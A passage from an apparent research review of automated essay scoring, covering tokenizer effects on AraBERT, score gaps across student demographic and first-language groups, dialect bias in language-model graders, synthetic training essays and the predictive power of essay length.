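| Network | Mismatched tokenizer | Matched, attached words separated | Matched, text as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT on the whole essay | 0.621 | — | 0.419 |
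| AraBERT on groups of sentences | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.505 |
| The same, scoring all traits | 0.650 | 0.593 | 0.457 |

The simple model matched the plain network's better result and beat the two complex networks in four of their six conditions. Scoring all the traits together made results worse every time. The highest figure, 0.666, is due in large part to luck. Processing groups of sentences improved on the plain network by 0.114 with one random seed but by only 0.014 and 0.008 with the other two.

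Suleiman and Goweder conclude that the tokenizer matters about four times as much as the design of the network, because changing the design never moved QWK by more than 0.045. That limit holds with the mismatched tokenizer, but with the text as it is, processing groups of sentences added 0.086, so the tokenizer matters closer to twice as much there.

The mismatch worked best, which is strange because the network was presumably looking up the wrong vectors for many word pieces. Suleiman and Goweder think the mismatch kept the network from memorizing details of the training prompts. PAES replaced words with parts of speech for a similar reason. If Suleiman and Goweder are right, much of what AraBERT had learned about Arabic words did not help the network score essays on a new prompt, and may have hindered it.

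Their early runs also used a flawed method to choose which version of a network to keep, taking the one with the highest QWK on the pooled essays from two prompts. A network that ranks the essays on each prompt well can still have a pooled QWK close to zero if it scores one prompt's essays too high and the other's too low. The choice then depends mostly on chance. For the controlled comparison, they calculated QWK for each prompt and averaged the results, which avoids most of this problem.

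## Score differences between groups of US students

A scoring program can be accurate for a school as a whole and still treat some students worse than others. Most of the public evidence on US students comes from the PERSUADE and ASAP 2.0 essay datasets, which include students' gender, race or ethnicity, economic status and English learner status.

### Gaps in average scores

*Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) lists the average scores that PERSUADE's human raters gave to different groups of students on a scale from 1 to 6. Female students averaged 3.43 and male students 3.20. White students averaged 3.42 and Black students 3.12. Students who qualified for federal assistance because of low family income averaged 2.98, and other students averaged 3.65.

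A program that matched these raters perfectly would show the same gaps, so a gap in a program's average scores is no evidence that the program added bias. The gap may come from unequal schooling, which affects how well students write, or from raters who underrate some students. Kwako and Ormerod point out that researchers can't separate these explanations using PERSUADE. To do that, they would need to match students of equal ability using other tasks known to be free of bias, and no public collection includes such tasks.

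Most studies therefore test whether a program's scores differ from the raters' scores in the same way for every group. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, look for similar accuracy in each group and an average error close to zero. A program that copies the raters' bias will still agree with them. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) stresses that such agreement is not full fairness, which concerns whether a score means the same thing for different groups.

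Comparing average errors can also mislead because many programs bunch their scores in the middle. Suppose a program gives every essay a score halfway between its true score and 3. A group with an average true score of 3.5 would get 3.25, a loss of 0.25 points, while a group with an average of 2.8 would get 2.9, a gain of 0.1. The program would seem to penalize the stronger group, even though it gives equally good essays equal scores.

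To avoid this problem, researchers compare students with equal human scores. If Black and White students' essays all got a 4 from the raters, but a program gives the Black students lower scores, bunching can't be the reason.

### How random error imitates bias

Random error in human scores makes this comparison less reliable. Some essays get a 4 because a rater was generous, and others because a rater was harsh. In a group that averages 2.8, far more essays deserve a 3 than a 5, so most of the mistaken 4s are too high. In a group that averages 3.5, the mistaken 4s are more evenly split between too high and too low.

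A standard formula gives the average true score of essays with a particular human score:

expected true score = reliability × human score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's human scores that comes from true differences between essays. It is about 0.75 for a single PERSUADE rater, judging by the correlation between two raters. For essays with a human score of 4:

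- In a group that averages 3.5, the expected true score is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 3.875.
- In a group that averages 2.8, it is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2.8 = 3.70.

A program that gave every essay exactly its true score would therefore score the second group 0.175 points lower at the same human score. A researcher could easily mistake this for bias. In general,

apparent bias = (1 − reliability) × difference between the group averages

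The apparent bias always runs in the same direction as the gap in human scores, so even a perfectly fair program will seem to widen that gap.

When each essay has two human scores, researchers can check for bias by matching students on the first rater's score and comparing the groups' scores from the second rater. If the raters' errors are random, the second rater will also seem to mark the lower-scoring group down by 0.175 points, and only a larger gap in the program's scores would suggest bias. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* includes a comparison with a second human rating among the group checks that Williamson and colleagues proposed in 2012. Studies of PERSUADE can't make this comparison because only one score per essay is public.

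### Nine scoring methods on PERSUADE

In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, Yang and colleagues also checked the fairness of their nine methods, five within-prompt and four cross-prompt, on 20,626 essays from 12 prompts. They used four measures. Here S is the program's score and H is the human score:

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy (OSA) | Share of the variation in squared errors, (S − H)², that group membership explains |
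| Overall score difference (OSD) | Share of the variation in S − H that group membership explains |
| Conditional score difference (CSD) | Additional share of the variation in S − H that group membership explains once H is taken into account |
| Mean absolute error difference (MAED) | Difference between two groups' average errors, ignoring whether scores are too high or too low |

A value of zero means no difference between groups. OSD can be misleading when a program bunches its scores, and CSD can be misleading when human scores contain random error.

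Within-prompt methods were more accurate than cross-prompt methods, but much of the gap comes from two weak cross-prompt methods. The best within-prompt method, the three-layer version of BERT, reached a QWK of 0.811. The best cross-prompt method, which used hand-made features and a support vector machine (an older type of statistical model), reached 0.744. A similar model that trained on the target prompt and also used features specific to it scored slightly lower, at 0.733.

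Among the five characteristics they examined, Yang and colleagues found bias most often for economic status and relatively little for gender. They also concluded that within-prompt methods were more often biased by economic status than cross-prompt methods. These are the numbers of prompts, out of 12, on which the within-prompt methods had a statistically significant difference:

| Within-prompt method | QWK | OSA | OSD | CSD |
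|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.733 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM | 0.739 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Dong's attention network | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R2BERT | 0.777 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| BERT, three layers | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

On OSA and OSD, the conclusion depends on including SKIPFLOW-LSTM, a 2018 network that measures how well the parts of an essay fit together. Without it, the cross-prompt methods would look more biased, averaging 0.5 prompts on OSA and 2.25 on OSD, compared with 0 and 0.5 for the within-prompt methods.

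SKIPFLOW-LSTM's fairness results are also hard to believe. On one prompt, its average error was 0.53 points, and the average errors for the two economic groups differed by 0.51. If the groups were about equal in size, the average error for one of them was only about 0.27 points. None of the nine methods had an overall error below 0.45 on that prompt. The researchers may have calculated fairness while the network's scores were still on a scale from 0 to 1. Every score would then be too low, and the students with the highest human scores would seem to have the largest errors. This would also explain why the network's OSA and OSD values are almost identical on most prompts.

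The CSD results don't depend on SKIPFLOW-LSTM, but random error in the human scores could explain them. The three most accurate networks had ten significant CSD values between them, ranging from 0.007 to 0.026, and no significant OSD values. A perfect program would show the same pattern. Its CSD would be about 0.025 if reliability is 0.75, the standard deviation of the scores is about one point and the economic groups differ by 0.67 points. It would be about 0.015 on a prompt where the groups differed by only 0.5 points.

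The study is therefore weak evidence that accurate within-prompt networks disadvantage poorer students. It also provides little evidence about any one racial or ethnic group, because Yang and colleagues compared White students with all others combined. If a program scored Asian students too high and Black students too low, the two errors could partly cancel out.

### Comparing students with equal human scores

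Kwako and Ormerod compared each group separately. Both work for Cambium Assessment, a testing company that offers automated scoring, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the bias of such scoring. They fine-tuned XLNet, a language model that can handle long essays, on about 12,400 PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. QWK was 0.864 over all the test essays. XLNet's average score was more than 0.15 standard deviations too high on two of the larger prompts, which were about driverless cars and compulsory extracurricular activities.

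To compare two groups, Kwako and Ormerod weighted the students so that both groups had the same distribution of human scores. XLNet then scored female students 0.06 standard deviations higher than male students, and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. Only these two differences were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both were in the same direction as the gaps in human scores, so Kwako and Ormerod concluded that XLNet had slightly magnified those gaps.

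The formula for apparent bias shows how much of this could be due to random error. The third column below is each human gap multiplied by 0.25. The human gaps are in points and XLNet's are in standard deviations, but one standard deviation is roughly one point on this scale.

| Comparison | Human gap | Expected from random error | XLNet, at equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female compared with male | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
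| Black compared with White | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Hispanic compared with White | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Asian compared with White | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Economically disadvantaged compared with others | −0.67 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| English learners compared with others | −0.66 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Students with disabilities compared with others | −0.61 | −0.15 | −0.07 |

Random error could account for both of the significant differences. For the last three groups, XLNet's gap is smaller than expected, so it may have scored these students slightly too high. If the published score combines two ratings, its reliability would be closer to 0.86, and the expected gaps would be a little over half as large. Random error would then explain about half of the Black–White difference, and most of the apparent overscoring would disappear.

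XLNet scored Asian students higher than White students with the same human scores, though the difference was not statistically significant. Random error does not explain this result, because raters scored Asian students slightly lower than White students on average. Some other trained scorers have also overrated Asian students.

Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that raters can be biased. XLNet could therefore be fairer than the raters even if it magnifies the gaps in their scores.

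### Can a scorer tell who wrote an essay?

A program with no information about the students could still treat groups differently if a student's group can be inferred from their writing. Kwako and Ormerod tested whether the internal representation of an essay that XLNet had learned for scoring could predict the writer's group. They measured success with kappa, which has the same scale as QWK. Nearly all the values were below 0.4, but kappa was 0.75 for English learners on a prompt about distance learning.

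This doesn't show that XLNet used a student's group to set the score. The groups differ in average score and essay length, so a representation that captures quality or length will predict group membership to some extent.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested GPT-4o on 5,592 PERSUADE essays from six prompts. In separate sessions, GPT-4o predicted each writer's gender, predicted whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay using the rubric and three scored examples. Its scores had a QWK of 0.629 with the raters' scores.

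GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of the essays, and 92% of those guesses were correct. Its scores showed little sign of gender bias, whether or not it had guessed correctly.

The model nearly always made a prediction about language background, and it was right 82% of the time, averaged over the prompts. Calling every student a native speaker would have been right 92% of the time. The distance-learning prompt was the exception, with the model right 86% of the time compared with 75% for calling everyone a native speaker. That prompt also had 374 of the 561 essays by non-native speakers, so it strongly affects the overall results.

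GPT-4o's average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers when it guessed a student's language background correctly, and 0.04 points smaller when it didn't. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that recognizing a student's background is linked to less fair scoring. But GPT-4o saw only the essay, so the learners it recognized were probably those whose English differed most from a native speaker's. Such essays may be harder for any program to score, whether or not it can identify the writer's background.

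These labels are also rough. PERSUADE records whether a school classifies a student as an English learner. A student who grew up speaking Spanish but is no longer classified that way would count as a native speaker here.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

Two ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays using only the rubric. The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education news organization, described the results from their unpublished June 2024 draft. Neither GPT-4o nor the human raters had information about the students' race or ethnicity.

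| | Human raters | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students, average score | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American students, average score | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |
| Number of essays with a 6 | 732 | 3 | −729 |

The difference was also about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students, so Asian American students lost roughly 0.2 points more than these groups. The Hechinger Report puts this extra loss at a quarter of a point. Johnson and Zhang called it unfair but could not explain it. Asian American students still had the highest average score of any group.

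The reporter, Jill Barshay, suggested that the missing 6s might be part of the reason, since Asian American students had the highest human scores. As a rough estimate, if human scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1, about 14% of Asian American students' essays would have a human score of 6, compared with the actual 6% for all students. If GPT-4o gave a 5 to every essay that deserved a 6, the missing 6s would lower Asian American students' average by 0.08 points more than the average for all students, which is less than half of the extra gap.

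But GPT-4o was also harsh on other strong essays. It gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that human raters had given a 5. Human raters scored Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall average, while GPT-4o scored them 0.4 points above it. If GPT-4o's scores generally rose by only two-thirds of a point for each point of human score, that alone would produce the entire 0.2-point difference. Rangel and Davalos found the same kind of bunching in the scores of open-weight models.

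But if bunching were the full explanation, GPT-4o should have taken fewer points from groups with lower averages. Black students average 0.3 points below White students in PERSUADE as a whole, so they should have lost about 0.1 points less. Both groups reportedly lost about 0.9 points, but rounding could hide a gap that small.

The results show that Asian American students would have lost more points than other groups if GPT-4o had been used in this way, but not that it would give an Asian American student a lower score than another student for an equally good essay. A school that ranked students across groups, or set a high pass mark, would have to deal with the larger loss whatever its cause.

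Trained scoring models have tended to err in the opposite direction. Besides XLNet's result, The Hechinger Report mentions a BERT-based program from a 2021 competition that scored Asian American students' answers about a reading passage higher than human raters did.

### ChatGPT on ASAP 2.0

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*. They used about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that were not in the public release, so the essays' scores could not have been in ChatGPT's training data. They gave ChatGPT 4o the rubric, a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that received each score. Several of the researchers belong to the team that built ASAP 2.0.

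The model gave no 6s and more 3s and 4s than the raters did. The lack of 6s matters little here because, according to the instructions, only 0.61% of essays had earned one, which would be about 32 of the 5,200.

Burleigh and colleagues reported the gaps in ChatGPT's average scores as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They treated a gap as meaningful in practice if d was at least 0.5:

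| Groups compared | Gap in ChatGPT's scores (d) |
|---|---|
| Black and Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.714 |
| Economically disadvantaged and others | 0.375 |
| English learners and others | 0.337 |
| Female and male | 0.078 |

These figures don't measure bias, because they compare ChatGPT's scores for different groups, and human raters also scored Black students lower than Asian students. The figures are also harder to interpret because ChatGPT's scores varied less than the raters' scores in every racial group. Since d divides a gap by the standard deviation, it can make the gap look larger in ChatGPT's scores than in the raters' scores. For example, a half-point gap is 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.71 if it is 0.7.

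A second analysis is more useful because it compares ChatGPT's average score with the raters' average for each group. All the differences were small, and the difference for Asian or Pacific Islander students was not statistically significant, whereas they lost 1.1 points in the ETS test. The instructions may explain this, since ETS gave GPT-4o no examples and did not tell it how common each score was, but the two tests also used different essays.

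Burleigh and colleagues concluded that bias was minimal and that ChatGPT's failure to separate strong essays from weak ones was a bigger problem. They recommend that a future study compare Black and Asian students whose essays are equally good. They also describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT gave higher scores when it was told the student was Black or White than when it was told the student was Hispanic or wasn't told the student's race. An experiment that changes only the description of the writer doesn't require matching students, but it can't reveal bias based on how students write. A school can prevent the bias it does reveal by leaving race out of the instructions.

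### Synthetic essays as a remedy

A program may score a small group's essays less accurately because it has few of them to learn from. Duplicating those essays in the training data doesn't help neural networks much, because the copies add no variety. ETS researchers have tried adding essays written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o instead.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each of seven PERSUADE prompts, first with student essays alone and then with synthetic essays added. GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote each synthetic essay from the rubric, a target score and five student essays with that score. The researchers used the target score in place of a human score, and no rater checked it.

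The researchers measured bias by rescaling the human and machine scores to have the same average and spread, then comparing each group's average human and machine scores. The rescaling removes the effect of scores bunching together. Models trained only on student essays overrated Asian or Pacific Islander students relative to the human scores. On the driverless-cars prompt, the difference was more than 0.2 standard deviations, twice the usual limit of 0.1. Adding synthetic essays to the training data reduced the difference to about 0.1 on that prompt and also reduced it on the other six.

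Each prompt has only 15 to 43 test essays by Asian or Pacific Islander students. If human and machine scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error is about 0.10 to 0.16, which is as large as the limit. A similar reduction on all seven prompts is more convincing than any single result, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Synthetic essays can also make a program less accurate. Adding them usually changed accuracy little, but on the prompt about the seagoing cowboy, adding GPT-4o's essays to the full set of student essays lowered QWK from 0.765 to 0.610. Adding GPT-4's essays instead raised it to 0.781.

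In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (August 2026), the same team, Badola, Zhang and Li, gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays by students of one racial or ethnic group. They asked the model to guess the group and then write new essays in a similar style. Both models guessed correctly about a third of the time. GPT-4 most often guessed Asian and GPT-4o most often guessed White, largely regardless of who had written the examples.

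Badola and colleagues then trained one scorer on all seven prompts, with and without the synthetic essays, and tested it on 2,000 student essays. They left out the synthetic essays based on White students' writing. The table shows the SMD for each group, where a positive value means that the scorer was more generous than the raters:

| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
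|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, group guessed correctly | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, group guessed wrongly | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| With GPT-4o essays, group guessed correctly | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| With GPT-4o essays, group guessed wrongly | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

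The original scorer gave every group scores that were too high by nearly the same amount. Adding the synthetic essays removed most of this shared error, and Badola and colleagues describe the resulting lower values as a reduction in bias. White students' SMD also fell, even though none of the added essays imitated their writing. The differences between groups did not shrink, and with GPT-4o's essays they grew slightly. Subtracting the same small amount from every score would have removed most of the original error without any synthetic essays.

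## Score differences by the writer's first language

A writer's first language can affect the errors they make in English, the words they choose and the way they organize an argument, and any of these may affect the score a program gives. PERSUADE's English learner labels don't identify a student's first language. TOEFL11 has 1,100 essays from each of 11 language groups, so researchers can use it to test for these effects.

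### Eleven languages and one fine-tuned model

In July 2026, Gayed tested a version of Gemma-3-27B that he had fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays from two prompts, one about cooperating with others and one about choosing what to study. The model scored all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, which were on eight other prompts. Its overall QWK was 0.702 and hardly depended on the prompt, at 0.716 on the two prompts closest in theme to the training essays and 0.698 on the other six.

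The model scores essays in half points from 0 to 5, but ETS published only a band for each essay: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gayed therefore compared the model's half-point scores for essays in the same band. In this table, the offset is how far a group's scores were above or below the average for their band, in standard deviations.

| First language | Essays that raters put in the high band | Offset | Medium essays the model got right | High essays the model got right |
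|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 64% | 86% |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 76% | 79% |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 79% | 80% |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 84% | 75% |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 87% | 74% |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 84% | 71% |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 89% | 69% |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 89% | 57% |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 90% | 59% |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 92% | 52% |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 88% | 58% |

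Speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band. The gap was smallest in the low band, at 0.21 points, and largest in the medium band, at 0.33. The 11 languages ranked in nearly the same order in each band.

A gap this large changes many students' results. The model put 48% of Japanese speakers' high-band essays in the medium band, compared with 14% of German speakers'. It also put 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

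### How much of the gap the human scores could explain

Gayed first checked whether the model favored the first languages most common in its training set, and it did not. The training set had 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, but their offsets were −0.34 and +0.11. Chinese speakers wrote the most training essays (83) and still had a negative offset. However, these counts don't show whether some groups' training essays had lower human scores, which the model could have learned to associate with those groups' style of English.

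Two explanations remain, and Gayed considers both possible. The model's scores may depend on features of the writing that the rubric doesn't cover, which would be bias, or the European group's essays may be better than the East Asian group's in the same band. A medium essay can be a 2.5 or a 3.5, and in a group with many high essays, more of the medium ones are likely to be 3.5s.

The table supports the second explanation. Across the 11 languages, the offset has a correlation of 0.94 with the share of essays in the high band. The offset follows that share more closely than it follows geography. Hindi speakers, with 58% of their essays in the high band, have nearly the same offset as French speakers. Arabic speakers, with 18%, have about the same offset as Chinese speakers. Italian is a European language, but only 28% of its speakers' essays are in the high band, and its offset is about zero.

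Random error in the human scores adds to the effect, because it makes a fair program seem to favor the stronger group, as in the PERSUADE comparisons. A rough calculation shows how much these two causes could explain. If each group's human scores follow a bell curve, the shares in the bands imply an average of about 3.6 for the European group and 3.1 for the East Asian group. Even a program with no error and no bias would then show these gaps:

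| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Expected if human reliability is 0.8 | Expected if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

At least two trained raters scored each essay, so 0.8 is a plausible reliability and 0.6 would be low. On that basis, wide bands and rater error explain between half and three-quarters of the gap, and bias may explain some of the rest.

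Comparing each group's overall averages is another check, and it largely avoids the problem because it doesn't select essays by their human scores. Gayed doesn't report these averages, but his accuracy figures set limits on them. Of the 1,100 essays by German speakers, the model placed at most 162 too high and at least 97 too low. The difference is at most 65 essays, which gives an SMD of no more than 0.11. For Japanese speakers, the SMD must be between −0.09 and +0.07. These two groups are near the extremes in the table, but their SMDs are within or close to the usual limits of 0.10 to 0.15.

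The model may underrate Korean speakers, whose SMD could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.02, and Chinese speakers, whose SMD could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.00. It also put more essays in the medium band than the raters did, which should lower the strongest groups' averages and raise the weakest groups'. German speakers could therefore have an SMD near zero even if the model has a small bias in their favor.

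The correlation of 0.94 doesn't rule out bias either, because a model that gave grammatical accuracy more weight than the rubric does would also favor the groups with the most essays rated high.

ETS's original half-point scores would show whether German speakers' medium essays really were closer to the top of the band. Separate scores from two raters would be more useful, because if the second rater's scores showed as large a gap between language groups as the model's among essays with the same first score, bias added by the model would not be needed to explain the gap. Gayed also calls for the original scores or a second rating, but the public collection has neither.

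Some of the published bands may also be wrong for the surviving text. The model was off by two full bands on only two essays. French speakers wrote both, and raters had placed both in the low band. The essays read as proficient English but break off mid-sentence, so the raters may have seen something different from what the model received.

### Other programs trained or tested on TOEFL essays

Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) had already tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 880 TOEFL11 essays, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. According to Gayed, the model was more lenient than the raters with all four groups, and most lenient with German speakers (SMD +0.29). It met ETS's reliability standards only for Spanish speakers.

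Gayed sees the similar result for German as a sign that the cause is the writing, not one model. Because Liu, Qi and Lu compared overall averages, random rater error can't easily explain an SMD of +0.29, but general leniency could explain part of it. If many of the German speakers' medium essays were just below the high band, a small rise in all scores would move more of their essays into that band than other groups'. The model had also trained on 2,640 essays from the same four groups and the same prompts, so its behavior may partly reflect that training set.

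An older program, ETS's e-rater, erred in the opposite direction. In a 2012 study described by The Hechinger Report, it tended to give TOEFL writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. One possible reason is that some of these writers had memorized well-structured paragraphs. Human raters easily noticed when such paragraphs were off topic, but e-rater did not detect this. Automated scoring can therefore raise or lower East Asian writers' scores, depending on what a program measures.

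### When GPT-4o recognizes a non-native speaker

Across PERSUADE as a whole, Yang and colleagues found larger scoring errors for writers GPT-4o correctly identified as non-native speakers than for those it correctly identified as native speakers, but the difference varied by prompt. Among these writers, errors were 0.17 points larger for non-native speakers on the distance-learning prompt, which had two-thirds of the non-native speakers. They were 0.19 points smaller for non-native speakers on the prompt about compulsory extracurricular activities and 0.05 points smaller on the one about community service. The five other prompts each had only 26 to 60 essays by non-native speakers, so these differences are imprecise.

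Yang and colleagues also fitted a regression that gave extra weight to the smaller group. It estimated an additional error of 0.50 for non-native speakers whom GPT-4o had recognized. But it also predicts errors below zero for some groups. An average error size can't be negative, so the regression probably used signed errors, which distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. If so, the 0.50 is a shift in one direction and doesn't by itself show a loss of accuracy.

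### Changing the language of an essay

Comparisons between groups always leave some doubt about whether the essays were equally good. Researchers can reduce that doubt by taking one essay, changing its language and scoring it again.

Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, did this with 5,875 ASAP essays on the four prompts that had no source text. They told GPT-4o to score each essay from 0 to 100 for content and to ignore language errors. They then used an algorithm to make four kinds of change:

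- spelling errors
- Spanish nouns in place of English ones, such as "Tierra" for "Earth"
- Spanish words that resemble the English, such as "océano" for "ocean"
- Spanglish, which mixes the two languages, as in "en la Earth"

The algorithm applied each kind of change to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the eligible words or phrases. GPT-4o also scored every original essay twice to show how much its scores varied when the essay stayed the same.

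Compared with this baseline, all four kinds of change lowered scores on average, and heavier changes generally lowered them more. Spelling errors had the largest effect, but the comparison is uneven because a fifth of an essay's words is far more than a fifth of its nouns. The weakest essays' scores often rose after the Spanish changes. They rose even more when GPT-4o scored the originals again, because an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a higher one.

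The changes also made scores less consistent. After the algorithm replaced 40% of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones, one weak essay's score fell from 45 to 0 and another's rose from 15 to 60. Meng and colleagues chose these as extreme cases, but the examples show that individual students' scores can have large errors even when the average loss is small.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote an answer to each of 20 essay prompts and then three altered versions of each answer. Two open-weight models scored them from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalize grammar, spelling, style, informal language or nonstandard English. The table shows the average number of points lost:

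| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same kinds of change made little difference to scores for answers in mathematics and programming. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the models are biased where judgment is more subjective. A simpler explanation may be that a solution to an equation stays correct in any wording, while the strength of an argument depends partly on its wording, so rewriting an essay in slang could weaken its argument even if every point remains. This explanation applies less to GPT-4o's response to misspellings, because they leave the argument intact.

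Neither experiment had human raters score the altered essays, so it is unclear whether people would have followed the same instructions any better. The artificial changes may also differ from what students do. Meng and colleagues advise caution because bilingual writers don't switch languages at random words.

Whether a lower score is unfair depends on the purpose of the assignment. The TOEFL measures English, so graders can properly deduct points for awkward phrasing, but they should not do so in a history class where the rubric covers only content. These experiments suggest that telling a language model to ignore language is not enough to make it do so.

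### Dialect

Some students who grow up speaking English use a dialect whose grammar differs from standard English. Most research on this has studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In AAVE, "She busy" means she is busy now, while "She be busy" means she is usually busy. A program trained mostly on standard English might treat both as mistakes.

Direct evidence on essays is limited. In *Language Models and Dialect Differences*, Ocumpaugh, Liu and Zambrano (2025) varied the features of African American Vernacular English in essays and had GPT-4 score them. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* that GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than human scores. Instructions that described the dialect reduced the remaining bias but did not eliminate it.

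Human raters are a poor standard for judging these score differences. *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* (Kim, Passonneau et al., 2025) cites Johnson and VanBrackle's 2012 study of state writing exams, in which raters failed essays with features of African American English more often than equally good essays with other nonstandard features. A program trained on such scores could learn the same bias.

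Siedahmed and colleagues studied mathematics explanations, where content should be easier to separate from grammar. They collected 394 answers with features of African American Vernacular English from schools with many African American students, and made a copy of each with one feature changed to standard English. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o gave the originals an average score of 1.36 and the copies 1.39, a difference that was not statistically significant.

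This is weak evidence that dialect has no effect, because many of the copies still had other AAVE features or misspellings. The margin of error, about 0.11 points, is also roughly what comparing two unrelated sets of answers would give. Comparing each answer with its own copy should have been more precise and might have revealed a smaller effect.

In a second test, the researchers told GPT-4o that answers might contain AAVE and that it should not grade them on dialect. Average scores rose by 0.34 for the originals and 0.26 for the copies. But the new instructions also changed the rubric. The first version required a "complete explanation or justification" for a 4, while the second required only complete and correct work. This easier standard may have caused much of the overall rise and most of the rise for the copies.

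Studies outside education have found clearer signs of dialect bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score text to train chatbots. These models often gave higher scores to text in mainstream English than to matching text in African American English. Their scores also agreed with human preferences 4% less often, on average, when the texts were in African American English.

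*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (May 2026) examined the traits that language models attribute to the writers of tweets. It found bias against African American Vernacular English both when models compared tweets and when they rated them one at a time. Naming the dialect often made the bias worse. Schools that score essays by comparing pairs, or that mention a student's dialect in the instructions, should therefore test for this bias on their own essays.

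A program can avoid some of these problems by scoring only the ideas in a text. Kim and colleagues used one called PyrEval in eighth-grade science classes, where 307 students explained the physics of a roller coaster they had designed. PyrEval checks for six main ideas, such as the law of conservation of energy, and shows students which ones it found. They compared its results with manual scoring and found that it did not penalize nonstandard grammar, such as "the roller coaster cart go down". This approach works when a teacher can list the expected ideas in advance, but it can't measure how well a student writes.

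## Essay length, surface features and nonsense essays

PyrEval checks essays for ideas that a teacher has listed in advance. Most essay scorers have no such list and learn whatever best predicts the raters' scores. One of the best predictors is essay length.

### How well length predicts a score

Li and Ng ranked their features by correlation with ASAP's human scores. The top three were measures of word variety, followed by the numbers of syllables, complex words, sentences and words. All of these tend to rise with essay length. Features that compare an essay's meaning with the prompt's were only moderately useful.

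Longer essays tend to get higher scores in newer collections too. In Rangel and Davalos's sample of 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays, human scores and word counts had a rank correlation of 0.73. The shortest fifth of the essays, with at most 234 words, averaged 1.88 on the scale from 1 to 6. The longest fifth, with at least 478 words, averaged 4.07. Kucia and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.71, on the same collection.

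A program can therefore get a respectable QWK just by counting words. Rangel and Davalos's length formula got 0.688, beating every open-weight language model that had only the rubric. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) set its length baseline without human scores, by spreading the essays' lengths over each prompt's score range, and got 0.523.

Such formulas don't always work on a new prompt. When Rangel and Davalos fitted their formula to six prompts and tested it on the seventh, QWK averaged 0.67 but was only 0.49 on the car-free cities prompt, which had the longest essays.

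### Three measurements and no training

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring zero-shot essay scoring*, built a scorer called EASY that uses only length, vocabulary diversity and grammar quality. Its formula is

score = ln(1 + n) × ln(1 + v) × (α + (1 − α) × g)

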